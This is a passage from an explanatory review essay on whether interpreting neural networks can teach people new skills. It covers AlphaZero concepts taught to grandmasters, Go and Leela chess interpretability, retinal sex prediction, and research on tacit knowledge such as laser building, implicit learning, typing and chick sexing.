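The bishop puzzle also raises doubt about whether the grandmasters lacked a concept. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that provoking a pawn move to weaken the enemy king is an old idea, but they see novelty in how AlphaZero combines it with the later queen sacrifice. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess, suggests a simpler explanation, that strong players often see the right idea but reject it because they miss a critical later move. In that case, AlphaZero's advantage in the puzzle would be in calculation.

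Better calculation does not easily explain the players' improvement, since a few hours with solved puzzles would hardly make a world champion calculate better. They may instead have learned to spend more time calculating moves they would normally dismiss.

Schut and colleagues call this possibility priming, meaning that the solutions may have taught the players to look for complicated, counterintuitive moves in general. They think top players are less prone to it because they look for such moves all the time. But the way the puzzles were chosen makes priming more plausible. The concepts came from positions on which even a slightly weaker AlphaZero had preferred another move, so "distrust the obvious move" would have been useful advice for many of the puzzles. The players also studied a mixture of three or four concepts without labels showing which puzzles belonged together, so a general lesson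 would have been easier to learn than several specific ones.

A control group could have separated the two. The experiment with student networks had one, which was taught with random positions, but the grandmaster study did not. Because each grandmaster studied different concepts, the researchers could have built a control from the existing puzzles by having each player also try another player's set before and after the lesson. If players improved by a similar amount on puzzles for concepts they had never studied, that would point to priming.

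The grandmasters also saw different puzzles before and after the lesson. The researchers assigned the puzzles to the two phases at random, which prevents systematic bias. But each phase had only four puzzles per concept, so one or two easy ones could produce most of the gains in the table.

The grandmasters' answers were scored against AlphaZero's move, but none of the filters described in the preprint requires every puzzle to have only one move that keeps the advantage. A grandmaster who found an equally good alternative would have been marked wrong, and one who learned which moves AlphaZero tends to play could have scored higher without playing any better. Using a strong engine to measure how much each chosen move worsened the position would have avoided both problems.

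No replication appears to have been published. Other researchers cannot repeat the search for concepts on AlphaZero, because its code and games are proprietary, but they could repeat the teaching, because Schut and colleagues have published all the positions they used. Repeating it with a larger group of strong players, and giving half of them positions chosen without any concept vector, would answer the main question.

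### What the vector contributed

The grandmasters saw only positions, moves and continuations, which anyone with access to AlphaZero could get by running it. Its activations determined only which positions were grouped together. If positions picked by a black-box rule, such as disagreement between two versions of AlphaZero, taught the players just as much, reading the activations would have added nothing to the lesson.

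The student networks learned more from prototypes than from random positions, which is some evidence that the grouping helps. However, the random positions came from AlphaZero's games in general, while the concepts came from positions where its two versions disagreed, so grouping was not the only difference. A stricter control would test whether a student learns a concept faster from that concept's prototypes than from a mixture of prototypes of many concepts.

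It is also unclear how much AlphaZero relies on these vectors. The inequalities tie each vector to lines that the search preferred, and the vectors come from late layers that are likely to influence the choice of move. But activation along a vector can be higher in good lines without causing AlphaZero to choose them. The main text of the published paper reports no experiment that strengthens or removes one of the new vectors to see whether AlphaZero's move changes.

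### Teaching without a definition

Schut and colleagues chose to teach the grandmasters by example because chess players already learn from sets of puzzles on a theme, and because this meant the researchers didn't have to invent a vocabulary. Trainees learn to sex day-old chicks in a similar way, from corrected examples. The method doesn't produce written descriptions of the concepts, so the researchers wrote the descriptions in the paper themselves, and they warn that these may miss much of the concepts' depth.

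The researchers suggest that the concept behind the bishop puzzle involves using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses for long-term and preventive purposes, often while improving the placement of the pieces. This description would fit many good plans. They also fitted a graph of how the new vectors relate to named concepts, which linked this one to gaining space and recapturing pieces. They concede that it is still unclear what the two example positions have in common for AlphaZero. Nobody has tried the equivalent of Hewitt's plug-in evaluation, which would be to give the written description to players who have not seen the examples and test whether it helps them.

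Recent attempts to put engine moves into words suggest that this would be difficult. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) had language models write short programs that define exactly what distinguishes positions after a good move from positions after a weaker one. They did not read the engine's internals. They scored each definition by its lowest accuracy on three groups of unseen positions, one of which consisted of near misses. The best system averaged 29.6 per cent, compared with 3.1 per cent when the same model was simply asked for an explanation. Most of the definitions from direct prompting picked up surface details, such as a queen on a certain square.

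Without a definition, a matching move is the only evidence that a player has learned AlphaZero's concept, and people can find the same move for different reasons. Kim and colleagues propose testing superhuman chess concepts more directly, by showing the learner a new position, asking whether the concept is present, and comparing the answer with the value computed from the machine. For Schut and colleagues' concepts, a player could say which of two continuations contains more of the idea, and the answer could be checked against the concept vector. Being primed to try surprising moves would help little here, particularly if both continuations were surprising. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) points out that the original study used only standard chess positions, so the test could also include positions from outside ordinary chess.

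## Go, later chess networks and retinal photographs

Schut and colleagues taught only four people, so it matters whether anyone has learned from a network's internals elsewhere. Go is the natural place to look. Its players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the world champion Lee Sedol. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (2022) reports that AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would choose its famous 37th move in the second game.

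### How Go players improved without interpretability

The same paper cites a comparison of 300 years of human games with the choices of a program like AlphaGo Zero, AlphaGo's self-taught successor. Human moves matched the program's increasingly often, with a steep rise from 2017, when such a program became available to the public. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (2025) describes these programs as ubiquitous in serious study. It also cites evidence that openings became more inventive and moves improved between 2018 and 2021.

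Watching the machine play does not seem to have been enough to improve players' decisions. *Computers and chess masters* reports Choi and colleagues' finding that the quality of individual decisions stayed roughly level until a free engine appeared in early 2017. Quality then rose by over half a percentage point within a year and levelled off about two points higher in under two years. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones. Shin and colleagues found no significant improvement among players in the Korean Army, who had no access to the engine, while players with access did improve. Soldiers may also have had less time to practise, so access may not explain the whole difference.

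Players can enter a position from their own game into an engine, see which move it recommends, then try another and see the reply. The grandmasters got much the same from AlphaZero, except that someone had chosen and grouped the positions for them. Interpretability therefore has to teach players more than an engine does, or teach them faster.

### Looking inside Go networks

Two attempts to interpret Go networks did not test this. Tomlin, He and Klein (2022), in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, collected about 10,000 games with move-by-move comments by volunteer reviewers. They used linear probes on the activations of two networks to predict whether the comment on a position used a particular Go term. One network was trained to imitate recorded games and the other by reinforcement learning, like AlphaGo Zero. The AUROC was 0.91 for both networks on "pincer",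 an attack on a stone approaching a corner. It was 0.80 and 0.86 on "ko", a repeating capture, and about 0.65 on "cut", a move that separates two groups of stones.

A probe can predict a word even if the network has no such concept. "Pincer", "joseki" and "fuseki" all scored highly, but they mostly concern the opening, so a probe that detected only how far the game had gone would do fairly well on all three. The ordinary word "opponents", included as a control, scored 0.85 and 0.89. Still, Go terms were more predictable than control words overall, and more so from the trained imitation network than from an untrained copy. Training therefore seems to have made some of this information easier to read, though the method can find only ideas that already have a name.

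Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game*, looked for ideas without names. They studied KataGo, a free program that has beaten top players, and asked how groups of stones affect its estimate of who will win. They chose ten stones on a board and ran the network on all 1,024 boards that result from removing some, all or none of them. They then calculated an interaction for each group of stones $S$:

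$$I(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(T)$$

Here $v(T)$ is White's estimated advantage when only the stones in $T$, out of the ten, are left on the board. For two stones, the interaction is the advantage with both, minus the advantage with each one alone, plus the advantage with neither. If these are 3, 1, 0.5 and 0, the interaction is 1.5, which is how much more the stones are worth together than separately. The researchers defined a similar quantity for groups in which any one stone is enough to produce the effect.

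A single board still needed 100 to 250 interactions, so the researchers picked out 50 groups of stones with guidance from professional players and calculated each group's overall contribution. Some results made sense to the professionals. In one game, adding a stone to a shape lowered the shape's value, and they recognised the extra stone as a wasted move. They found other results confusing. One group of three stones scored 1.00, which favours White, but replacing one of its stones with another changed the score to −1.15, which favours Black.

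The confusing groups may reflect something people don't know about Go, or they may be artefacts of the method. Removing stones produces boards unlike those in real games. For example, the network's estimates flatten out when one colour heavily outnumbers the other, and Zhou and colleagues had to correct for this. The professionals were also co-authors, and the researchers did not test whether studying the groups improved anyone's play. The method aims to explain the network but treats it as a black box, using only its output on altered boards.

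### Do deep layers hold alien concepts?

*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) examined a transformer that plays chess at grandmaster level without searching ahead. It used probes to test for six human concepts, such as control of the centre and knight outposts (advanced squares where a knight is hard to dislodge). The probes were up to 85 per cent accurate in early layers, but accuracy fell to between 50 and 65 per cent by layer 15 of 18. The paper concludes that the deeper layers, which produce the strong play, drift towards "alien" representations.

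The concepts might instead survive in a form the probes miss, and the paper's results give some reason to think so. One of its three probes, a small neural network, read the activations at every position in the input. Even on ordinary chess, it usually scored 15 to 20 points below the simplest probe. Since it had more information, its low scores probably reflect the difficulty of training it on a small set of labelled chess positions. The same difficulty could affect the other probes in deep layers, where the activations also contain whatever the earlier layers have added. A third possibility is that the chess network no longer needs the concepts in deep layers because it has already used them to judge the move.

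The paper also tested Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting positions so that memorised openings are useless. It reports that recognition of the concepts dropped by 10 to 20 per cent and attributes this to memorisation, but the drops in its results table are between 1 and 12 percentage points. The network also plays Chess960 closer to amateur level, so these results are weak evidence about the concepts it uses when it plays well.

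Other networks do not show the same decline. In Tomlin and colleagues' Go networks, the terms from comments were easiest to read in later layers, and many of AlphaZero's chess concepts levelled off about halfway through without disappearing. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), Lin, Jin and colleagues also found recognisable features near the output of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine built on AlphaZero's method. They used variants of the sparse autoencoder that approximate what each layer computes, and checked their feature labels against hand-written rules. One feature in layer 13 marked squares where the player's queen or rook could give checkmate. The rule held for 64.5 per cent of the feature's activations, and the feature was active in 75.2 per cent of the cases the rule covered.

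The researchers also tested whether the network uses such features. In their main example, White can give checkmate by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen, supported by a bishop. Leela's network, playing without search, gave this move a probability of 28.8 per cent and gave another capture a higher probability. A feature for squares defended by the enemy rook was active on a neighbouring square. When the researchers copied its activity to h7, as if the rook defended the pawn, the probability of the checkmate fell to 9.3 per cent. Deleting the feature for White's pawn on g2 instead raised the probability to 90.6 per cent. This was nearly the same effect as taking the pawn off the board, which raised it to 91.7 per cent.

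This is much stronger evidence of use than a probe can give, but it comes mostly from one position, and the features involved represent familiar ideas. Lin and colleagues could not interpret every feature. Some may be alien, but a feature can also look meaningless because of how people display it. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied a network trained to predict human moves. Some of its features were hard to interpret from the positions that activated them most, but became clear once the researchers marked the individual squares involved. They call this analysis preliminary, and a network that imitates people is likely to have human concepts.

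### Checkmates found and then dropped

A network can also compute a good move and play another. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) built a logit lens for Leela that lists the moves each layer favours. In many puzzles, a middle layer favoured the winning move, sometimes an immediate checkmate, but the final output was a different one. They call these "forgotten puzzles". Of the 8,648 they studied closely, 87.3 per cent involved a sacrifice, and the network usually replaced the solution with a quiet move.

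With 15 layers, one might favour the right move by luck, so the researchers looked for and found signs that the network had also worked out the later moves of the solution. They then pushed the activations in layer 13 away from a direction associated with reducing the opponent's threats, which recovered 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. But in a general collection, the same push also solved 34.4 per cent of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. This suggests that the push makes the network play more aggressively, which tends to help in puzzles, as well as releasing solutions the network had already found.

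Most of these solutions can be found without the lens. Besides choosing moves, Leela's network estimates who will win. In 97.0 per cent of forgotten puzzles, this estimate favoured the position after the correct move over the position after the move the network chose. Running the network on the position after each legal move and comparing the estimates would therefore often reveal the solution. When Monroe and colleagues chose moves this way with another Leela network, its accuracy on puzzles rose from 93.5 to 97.2 per cent. The forgotten puzzles clearly show that a network can have information its move does not reflect, but by the best-question test the network can express most of that information.

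### What a good move makes true

Press and Golubev, whose language models explained chess moves with short programs, got their best results from a black-box method called BinProp. A language model proposes yes-or-no properties of a position, and BinProp measures how much more often a property $f$ holds in winning positions than in losing ones:

$$\Delta(f) = \Pr(f \mid \text{winning}) - \Pr(f \mid \text{losing})$$

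For example, the player to move is ahead in material in 61.5 per cent of the winning positions and 5.5 per cent of the losing ones, a difference of 56 points. BinProp keeps a property if the difference exceeds 1 point and the property does not largely duplicate a better one. After 100 rounds, it can explain a move by picking properties that tend to appear in the continuations of that move but not in those of a weaker one.

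With BinProp, the average generalization score of eight language models rose from 0.079 to 0.235. All eight also improved in Go, where the model that scored highest with BinProp rose from 0.159 to 0.314. A comparison with an earlier method bears directly on whether reading activations helps. That method bases its commentary on probes of Leela for 21 known concepts. It raised the score of the language model that did best with BinProp from 0.031 to 0.051, a much smaller gain than BinProp's. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the earlier method, because its commentary had to be turned into programs in another step before scoring.

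Even the best scores are low. Since the score is the lowest of three accuracies, each on eight positions, random guessing would average about 0.35. Real properties can score lower because related positions have much in common, and a property that holds in all of them scores zero. Part of BinProp's gain may therefore come from choosing properties that vary more between positions. But the score does seem to measure something about chess, since sets of properties with higher scores agreed more often with the engine Stockfish about which of two continuations was better, with a correlation of 0.66.

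Fifteen titled players preferred BinProp's explanations in 59.9 per cent of 232 choices, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 48.5 to 70.9, so they may have had no preference. Most of the models' collections of properties included familiar ideas such as a material lead or having both bishops. A few properties were odder, such as one that counts material only on the 16 central squares. Nobody tested whether the explanations made the players better at chess.

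### Telling sex from the back of the eye

*Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2026) describes gameplay as a rare example of machine-discovered strategies shaping how people solve problems. In games, though, the engine that supplies a new idea is usually also used to check whether a player has applied it correctly. For medical images, the correct answer can be known independently of the network.

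In 2018, Poplin and colleagues reported that a network could tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye, with an AUROC of 0.97. Eye specialists knew of no visible difference between the sexes. In 2020, Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues noted that nobody had yet replicated the result (*Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*). In 2021, Korot, Pontikos and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.93 with a tool that requires no programming (*Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*). Their model was right for 78.6 per cent of photographs from a separate hospital, and for 85.4 per cent of those without disease at the centre of the retina.

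Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, tried to turn this ability into something people could learn. They trained their own network on photographs of healthy eyes and used standard interpretability tools to visualise what influenced its decisions. Such tools can highlight a region without showing what matters about it, so the researchers used the images only as a source of ideas and listed 14 measurable ways male and female eyes might differ.

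They tested all 14 on 100 new photographs and found nine significant differences. They then retested those nine on another 400 photographs, correcting for multiple comparisons, and confirmed five. In male eyes, the blood vessels were longer, had more branches and more nodes, and covered more of the upper outer part of the retina. The area around the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, was also darker. The four blood vessel findings may largely reflect a single difference.

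The researchers then trained 26 ophthalmologists to use these features. Before training, the ophthalmologists did no better than chance or than 31 non-experts. After training, their performance was 2.63 standard deviations better. This is a very large effect by the usual standards, but it does not show how many photographs they classified correctly.

This is better evidence of human learning than the grandmaster study, because more people took part and the correct answers came from patient records. But its controls have a similar gap. The study compared experts with non-experts and had no group that studied labelled photographs without hearing about the features. People can learn to sort images from corrected examples alone, so the practice may have contributed more than the descriptions.

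It is also unclear how much the network's internals contributed. Yamashita and colleagues, inspired by the networks' success, measured about 40 features chosen from clinical knowledge and combined those that differed between the sexes, reaching an AUROC of 0.78. Delavari and colleagues object that this study did not correct for testing so many features at once. Still, the study suggests that knowing a difference exists may be enough for people to start finding it. The networks scored far higher, so those features leave out much of what a network can detect.

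Confirming the five differences also did not show that the network relies on them, because the tests measured only eyes. Researchers could check this by editing photographs, for example by darkening the area around the optic disc, and seeing whether the network's prediction changes.

Discovering features is still difficult when researchers do not know what they are looking for. *The Clinical Significance of Imaging Biomarkers Discoverable by Anomaly Detection Methods* (Wittmann, Seeböck and colleagues, 2026) reviews methods that search retinal images for abnormalities without labelled examples. These methods can recover established signs of disease, but they are better at finding those with strong contrast and clear structure, and still have difficulty with fainter ones.

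## Human skills that experts cannot fully describe

The retinal network sorted photographs accurately but produced no explanation that ophthalmologists could learn from. Skilled people can at least answer questions, though their answers often leave out much of what they do. Polanyi's *The Tacit Dimension* starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". Later studies suggest that someone can often put this knowledge into words, though not always the expert.

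### Why people cannot tell

Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, gives the example of a cyclist who keeps their balance but cannot say how. In his account, people using any skill rely on many details while attending to something else, as a reader relies on the shapes of letters while attending to the sentence. Polanyi argues that nobody can rely on a detail in this way and attend to it at the same time, and that attending wholly to the detail destroys its meaning. If he is right, asking experts about a detail disturbs the way they normally rely on it.

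In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins divides tacit knowledge into relational, somatic and collective knowledge. According to the publisher's summary of his *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, relational tacit knowledge consists of things people could describe if someone put in the effort. Somatic tacit knowledge consists of things the body can do, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people acquire it by taking part in its life.

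An algebra example from Collins's first paper fits the collective kind. A student has to know that $x$ means the same in chalk as in print, that a capital $X$ sometimes means something else, and that $x$ can stand for different numbers in different equations. Anyone who tries to write all this down ends up listing the ways people have used $x$ so far, which doesn't determine how to use it next time.

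### Lasers that would not work

*The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) is mainly about physicists learning to build a TEA laser, a gas laser that operates at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory announced it in 1970. By the summer of 1971, seven British laboratories had built one or were trying to, and Collins interviewed members of all seven. Nobody he spoke to had succeeded from written sources alone, although several had tried. The laboratories learned through visits, telephone calls and the movement of staff. Fetz and Collins record that everyone with a working laser had spent time with someone who already had one.

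Contact alone was not enough. Visitors often went home, failed, and had to visit or phone again, because their hosts did not know which features of their own laser mattered. One laboratory received equations for the shape of the electrodes and got the impression that it had to machine them very precisely, which it could not do. Another British laboratory made a working laser with electrodes roughly filed into shape, and an American one made a working laser with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

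The opposite mistake was to overlook an important detail. In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins describes builders who worked from a circuit diagram and naturally stood the heavy capacitor on the bench. This made its wire to the top electrode too long, and the wire's inductance (its opposition to changes in current) stopped the laser from working. People who had seen a working laser built a metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode. They could copy this detail even if neither they nor their hosts knew it was crucial.

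The laboratories were also competing, so tacit knowledge does not explain every failure. Some answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing, and one scientist admitted to telling "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". An outsider sees the same gap in the instructions whether the expert is withholding a detail or has never noticed it, and the same problem arises when a language model leaves something out. Collins could tell some of these cases apart by questioning people closely, but he did not estimate how much of the trouble each caused. Western scientists took roughly 20 years to repeat a Russian measurement on sapphire, and *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) attributes at least part of that delay to a failure to pass on tacit knowledge.

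### Learning that people could not report

Psychologists have tried to produce such gaps in the laboratory, where they can measure what people have learned separately from what they can report. *Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems* (Shanks and St. John, 1994) reviews the main experiments. In one from 1967, Arthur Reber asked people to memorise strings of letters generated by a small artificial grammar, a diagram that determines which letter may come next. A typical grammar of this kind produces strings such as MVT, MTTV and VXVRXR. The participants then judged whether new strings followed the same rules. They classified 79 per cent of 44 strings correctly but could not state the rules. Reber called this implicit learning and held that people had acquired the abstract rules without being aware of them.

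In 1984, Berry and Broadbent had people learn to control an interactive system. The best-known version was a simulated factory, but another used a computer "person". Participants typed an attitude, such as "polite", and the computer replied with its own, such as "unfriendly". Participants tried to make the computer friendly. A simple numerical formula determined each reply from the participant's latest attitude and the computer's previous one.

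Participants did better in their second block of 30 trials than in their first, but they scored no higher on a questionnaire about how the system worked. When Berry and Broadbent explained the formula to people between two sets of trials, those people scored higher on the questionnaire than others did but were no better at controlling the computer.

Typing is a real skill that shows a similar gap. Snyder, Ashitaka and colleagues (2013), in *What skilled typists don't know about the QWERTY keyboard*, tested what typists could report about the positions of the keys. The 100 participants averaged 72 words a minute with 94 per cent accuracy, but when they had 80 seconds to fill in a blank keyboard, they placed an average of only 15 letters correctly (Vanderbilt University, *Study gives new meaning to 'let your fingers do the walking'*, 2013).

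A common theory is that skills begin as conscious knowledge, which fades with practice. To test this, the researchers had 24 skilled typists learn the Dvorak keyboard, which has a different layout. Even after this recent training, the typists could place only 17 letters on average. The researchers concluded that typists may never consciously learn most of the positions.

Accuracy depended on how the researchers asked. On the ordinary keyboard, it was 79 per cent when they asked about one key at a time and 57 per cent when they asked people to fill in the whole layout. In *Do you know where your fingers have been?* (2010), typists judged the direction from one key to another more accurately if they typed the two letters first than if they only imagined the keyboard. Typing seems to let people find out what they know by watching or feeling their fingers.

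### Asking for the wrong information

Shanks and St. John argue that experiments like these show unconscious learning only if they meet two conditions. To meet the information criterion, the researcher must show that the information participants are asked to report is what improved their performance. To meet the sensitivity criterion, the test of awareness must detect all the relevant conscious knowledge. In practice, it should be at least as good at drawing out that knowledge as the performance test is.

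An experiment from the 1950s shows how a poor question can create a gap between what people know and what they report. People said whatever words came to mind, and the experimenter murmured "umhmm" after every plural noun. They began to say more plurals, but apparently could not report that plurals earned the approval. In 1961, Dulany showed that they believed the experimenter wanted them to stay within one category of things. Someone who said "emeralds" and heard "umhmm" would go on to "rubies", which is also a plural. They knew the rule they were following, but the experimenter had asked about a different one.

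Reber's participants may have been in the same position. Suppose someone has memorised MVT and MTTV, and so has seen the letter pairs MV, VT, MT, TT and TV. The new string MTTTVT will look familiar because it contains only these pairs, while MXT will look wrong because MX and XT are new. This person can judge both strings without knowing the grammar. They have no good answer to "What are the rules?", but if asked which letters can follow M, they can answer T or V.

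The evidence that people rely on such fragments is fairly strong. In a recognition test by Perruchet and Pacteau, trained participants judged only 3 of the 25 letter pairs they had seen to be less familiar than any new pair. They were also much better at rejecting strings with forbidden pairs than strings with permitted pairs in a forbidden order. Servan-Schreiber and Anderson found that people wrongly accepted 50 per cent of strings made of familiar chunks in the wrong order, but only 26 per cent of strings that broke up the chunks.

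Berry and Broadbent's results have a similar explanation. Participants might have learned what to type in particular situations, which would help them control the computer but not answer questions about its general structure. Being told the formula would help a person answer those questions but not control the computer.

The sensitivity criterion concerns how hard it is for people to retrieve what they know when they are questioned. In an experiment by Lewicki and colleagues, people pressed a button to show which quarter of a screen a target was in. Its positions on four earlier trials determined its position on the seventh. People got faster at the seventh trial over 4,608 repetitions, but none came close to reporting a rule. But to count as aware, they had to recall a complete sequence of positions. Knowing only the target's position on the sixth trial was useful, because after one of the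 possible positions, two quarters of the screen were twice as likely as the others on the seventh. People also answered the questions without the screen, the buttons or the rhythm of the task, all of which might have prompted their memories.

Twenty years later, Newell and Shanks, in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, set out four requirements for questions about awareness. They renamed the information criterion "relevance" and kept sensitivity. They added reliability, meaning that answers should not depend on things like a wish to please the experimenter, and immediacy, meaning that questions should be asked before people forget. By these standards, they found little convincing evidence that unconscious influences affect decisions. Their review also covers people's reports about the causes of their own choices, where asking about the wrong thing can mislead in the same way.

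Testing awareness immediately can disturb the learner. Shanks and St. John cite a conditioning study in which people tested after learning seemed to be aware of 18 per cent of the relationships between stimuli. When the researchers also asked about awareness during learning, the figure was 77 per cent. The questions had drawn attention to the relationships. This fits Polanyi's warning that paying attention to something changes it, though here it gave people knowledge instead of destroying it.

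Shanks and St. John accept that people often perform better than they can explain, and doubt only that the original learning was unconscious. Whether people can state their knowledge is a separate question, and it matters more for recovering unspoken knowledge. If Reber's participants had learned letter pairs, they left most of that knowledge unstated when asked an open question but stated much of it when asked a better one. Null results from probes of a neural network are similarly hard to interpret, because a better probe might find the knowledge.

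### What remains after a better question

Some evidence is harder to explain by knowledge of fragments. After seeing letter strings, people in a study by Altmann and colleagues could distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sequences of musical tones slightly better than chance. Knowing letter pairs alone would not help with tones, so people must have learned something more abstract. The benefit was only about 5 percentage points, and Shanks and St. John suggest that people might have been able to report simple regularities, such as that the first two symbols always differ.

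People also leave things out when they explain their judgements one by one. Reber and Allen asked people for reasons as they classified strings and got them for 821 of 2,000 judgements. Many of the rest may have been guesses. In a study by Mathews and colleagues, trained participants stopped from time to time to write instructions for an imaginary partner. Other people given these instructions did worse than the writers. This comes closer to measuring what a teacher leaves out, but the writers had to recall everything without prompts and might have said more with them.

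Dienes and colleagues showed people the beginning of a string, such as VXT, and asked which letters could come next. This test was more sensitive than the grammaticality test, and Shanks and St. John count the answers as conscious knowledge. Reber and his colleagues, who defend implicit learning, objected that in this kind of test someone might choose the right letter only because it felt right, without knowing why. Shanks and St. John answer that rejecting such tests leaves only free verbal report, which may never be sensitive enough. Neither side has a test that the other must accept, since a correct choice can show that someone has information without showing how they got it.

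One way out would be to show that two kinds of learning respond differently to the same disturbance. Hayes and Broadbent tried this in 1988 with the computer person. They numbered its twelve attitudes from very unfriendly to loving and used two formulas:

$$O_t = I_t - 2 + r \qquad \text{or} \qquad O_t = I_{t-1} - 2 + r$$

Here $O_t$ is the computer's attitude on trial $t$, $I_t$ is the participant's, and $r$ is randomly −1, 0 or 1. With the first formula, a participant who types attitude 9 immediately gets a reply of 6, 7 or 8. With the second, the effect comes one trial later. People described the immediate version accurately and the delayed one very poorly.

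Hayes and Broadbent then changed the −2 to +2 without warning. The change hurt performance more in the delayed version, but when people also had to generate random letters or digits, it hurt performance more in the immediate one. This reversal would be expected if the extra task occupied a conscious system and left an unconscious one free. But Green and Shanks could not reproduce either result. They suspected that the original study had included people who had learned very little before the change.

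Researchers who replied to Newell and Shanks conceded part of their case. McLaren, Dunn and colleagues (2014) agreed that research had not established an "intelligent cognitive unconscious", but warned against concluding that unconscious influences do not or could not exist. Ogilvie and Carruthers (2014), in *Better tests of consciousness are needed*, welcomed sounder methods but thought the scepticism unwarranted. Reber (2013), who is not the Reber of the grammar experiments, traced much of the controversy to defining a kind of memory by the absence of awareness, which nobody can prove. Researchers can instead define it by brain system, as any memory that does not depend on the medial temporal lobe. That definition is precise, but he conceded that it does not directly show how the two kinds of memory work.

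More recent evidence suggests that even a correct report may not reveal what a skill depends on. In the 2023 study *Chord skill*, 32 people practised pressing several keys at once. Afterwards, 20 could write down exactly which combinations they had practised, but those with better explicit knowledge were not measurably faster. With so few people, the study could have missed a modest relationship. Participants also said they had often worked out the answers from the skill itself, as the typists who pressed keys before answering may have done. A person can therefore pass a test of explicit knowledge by using tacit knowledge and observing the result.

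### Chick sexing in one minute

Hatcheries need to separate male and female chicks within hours of hatching, when the only visible difference is in a structure about the size of a pinhead. *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) reports that experts often claim to have no idea how they decide. In *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, Biederman and Shiffrar (1987) tried to find out what experts were seeing.

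Biederman had looked at a published set of 18 pictures of chicks' genitals on and off for almost two decades without finding the difference between males and females. He and Shiffrar then watched and interviewed Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks over 50 years, and asked him to circle the important part of each picture. Once they knew where to look, the difference was simple. A structure called the bead bulges outwards in males and is flat or concave in females. They sketched the two shapes, and Carlson agreed that these were what mattered. Carlson had been able to point to the relevant feature before anyone had described it clearly.

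They turned this into a sheet of instructions that took about a minute to read. It told readers where to find the bead, and explained that a male's looks round, like a ball or a watermelon, while a female's looks flattish or pointed, like an upside-down pine tree. Novices sorted the 18 pictures, read the sheet and sorted them again in a different order. Their accuracy rose from 60.5 to 84 per cent. A group that got no instructions went from 59 to 54 per cent. Nobody in either group learned which answers were right, so the improvement must have come from the description and not from corrected practice. (The two groups of novices came from different universities, but they started at about the same level.)

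Five professional sexers scored only 72 per cent on the same pictures, although they reported accuracy of over 99 per cent at their best on live birds. The novices' higher scores did not make them better sexers in practice. The pictures had originally been chosen to show rare and difficult types, and some were misleading. All five professionals misjudged one in which a concave bead seemed to bulge. They also could not press on the bead to see how its shape changed, as they can with a live chick. When Biederman and Shiffrar weighted the pictures by how common each type is, the professionals' expected accuracy rose to 84 per cent and the instructed novices' to 90 per cent.

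The pattern of mistakes is better evidence that the description captured what experts use. The correlation between novices' and professionals' accuracy on individual pictures rose from 0.21 before the instructions to 0.82 afterwards, so the two groups now tended to find the same pictures difficult. This suggests that both were judging by the bead, but it does not prove that its contour decided the experts' answers. Biederman and Shiffrar could have tested that by altering the contour in the pictures, which would be the human equivalent of changing an activation in a model.

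The sexers could also describe their method better than their reputation suggests. They said they looked for the bead, and some described males as "round" and females as "pointy". Yet none remembered seeing simple diagrams of the difference during their training. They had learned by sexing live chicks and having experts check their answers, and they talked about learning "types". One said there were 45 types for each sex, and another had heard there were more than a thousand.

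Those types probably account for much of what the sheet left out. The professionals estimated that it took them an average of 2.4 months to reach 95 per cent accuracy, but between two and six years to reach their peak, largely because some types are rare. They never misclassified the most common types in the pictures. The contour rule covers most chicks, and experts seem to classify many of the rest by remembering particular cases, much as Reber's participants may have remembered pieces of strings. Biederman and Shiffrar suggest that people would learn the rare types faster from an album of them. Their novices would still have had to learn to hold a chick and expose the bead without injuring the bird.

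### Which kinds an outsider can recover

Cognitive task analysis refers to methods that draw out expert knowledge by taking people through particular cases and asking what they noticed and decided at each point. Biederman and Shiffrar called their work an expert systems analysis, but it followed much the same approach. They also tested whether the resulting description helped people who lacked the skill. Without such a test, a fluent expert and a careful interviewer could agree on an account that leaves out the essential part, as the laser builders' equations for the electrodes did.

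These cases show that outsiders can recover relational tacit knowledge. Once someone has noticed that the contour of the bead and the length of the capacitor's wire matter, each can be described in a sentence. Nobody had to look inside a brain to find them. Observation, pictures and better questions revealed the sexers' knowledge, and these are closer to black-box methods than to white-box ones. However, Carlson's help was essential, and a chess network cannot help by circling the part of the board it relies on.

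An outsider can recover information about a skill that depends on somatic tacit knowledge without being able to pass on the skill. For example, anyone can learn the layout of a keyboard by looking at it, and which finger a typist uses for each key by filming their hands. Someone who memorised all this would fill in a blank keyboard better than most typists but would still type slowly. A description might shorten the practice a beginner needs, but none of these studies measured how much.

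None of them recovered collective tacit knowledge either. Builders learned to make lasers work by spending time with other physicists, but much of what they learned, such as where to put the capacitor, turned out to be relational. To test collective tacit knowledge, someone would have to write down a practice like the use of $x$ in algebra, give the description to someone outside the community, and see whether that person could handle cases it did not mention.

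## How accurate human verbal reports are, and what brain decoding adds

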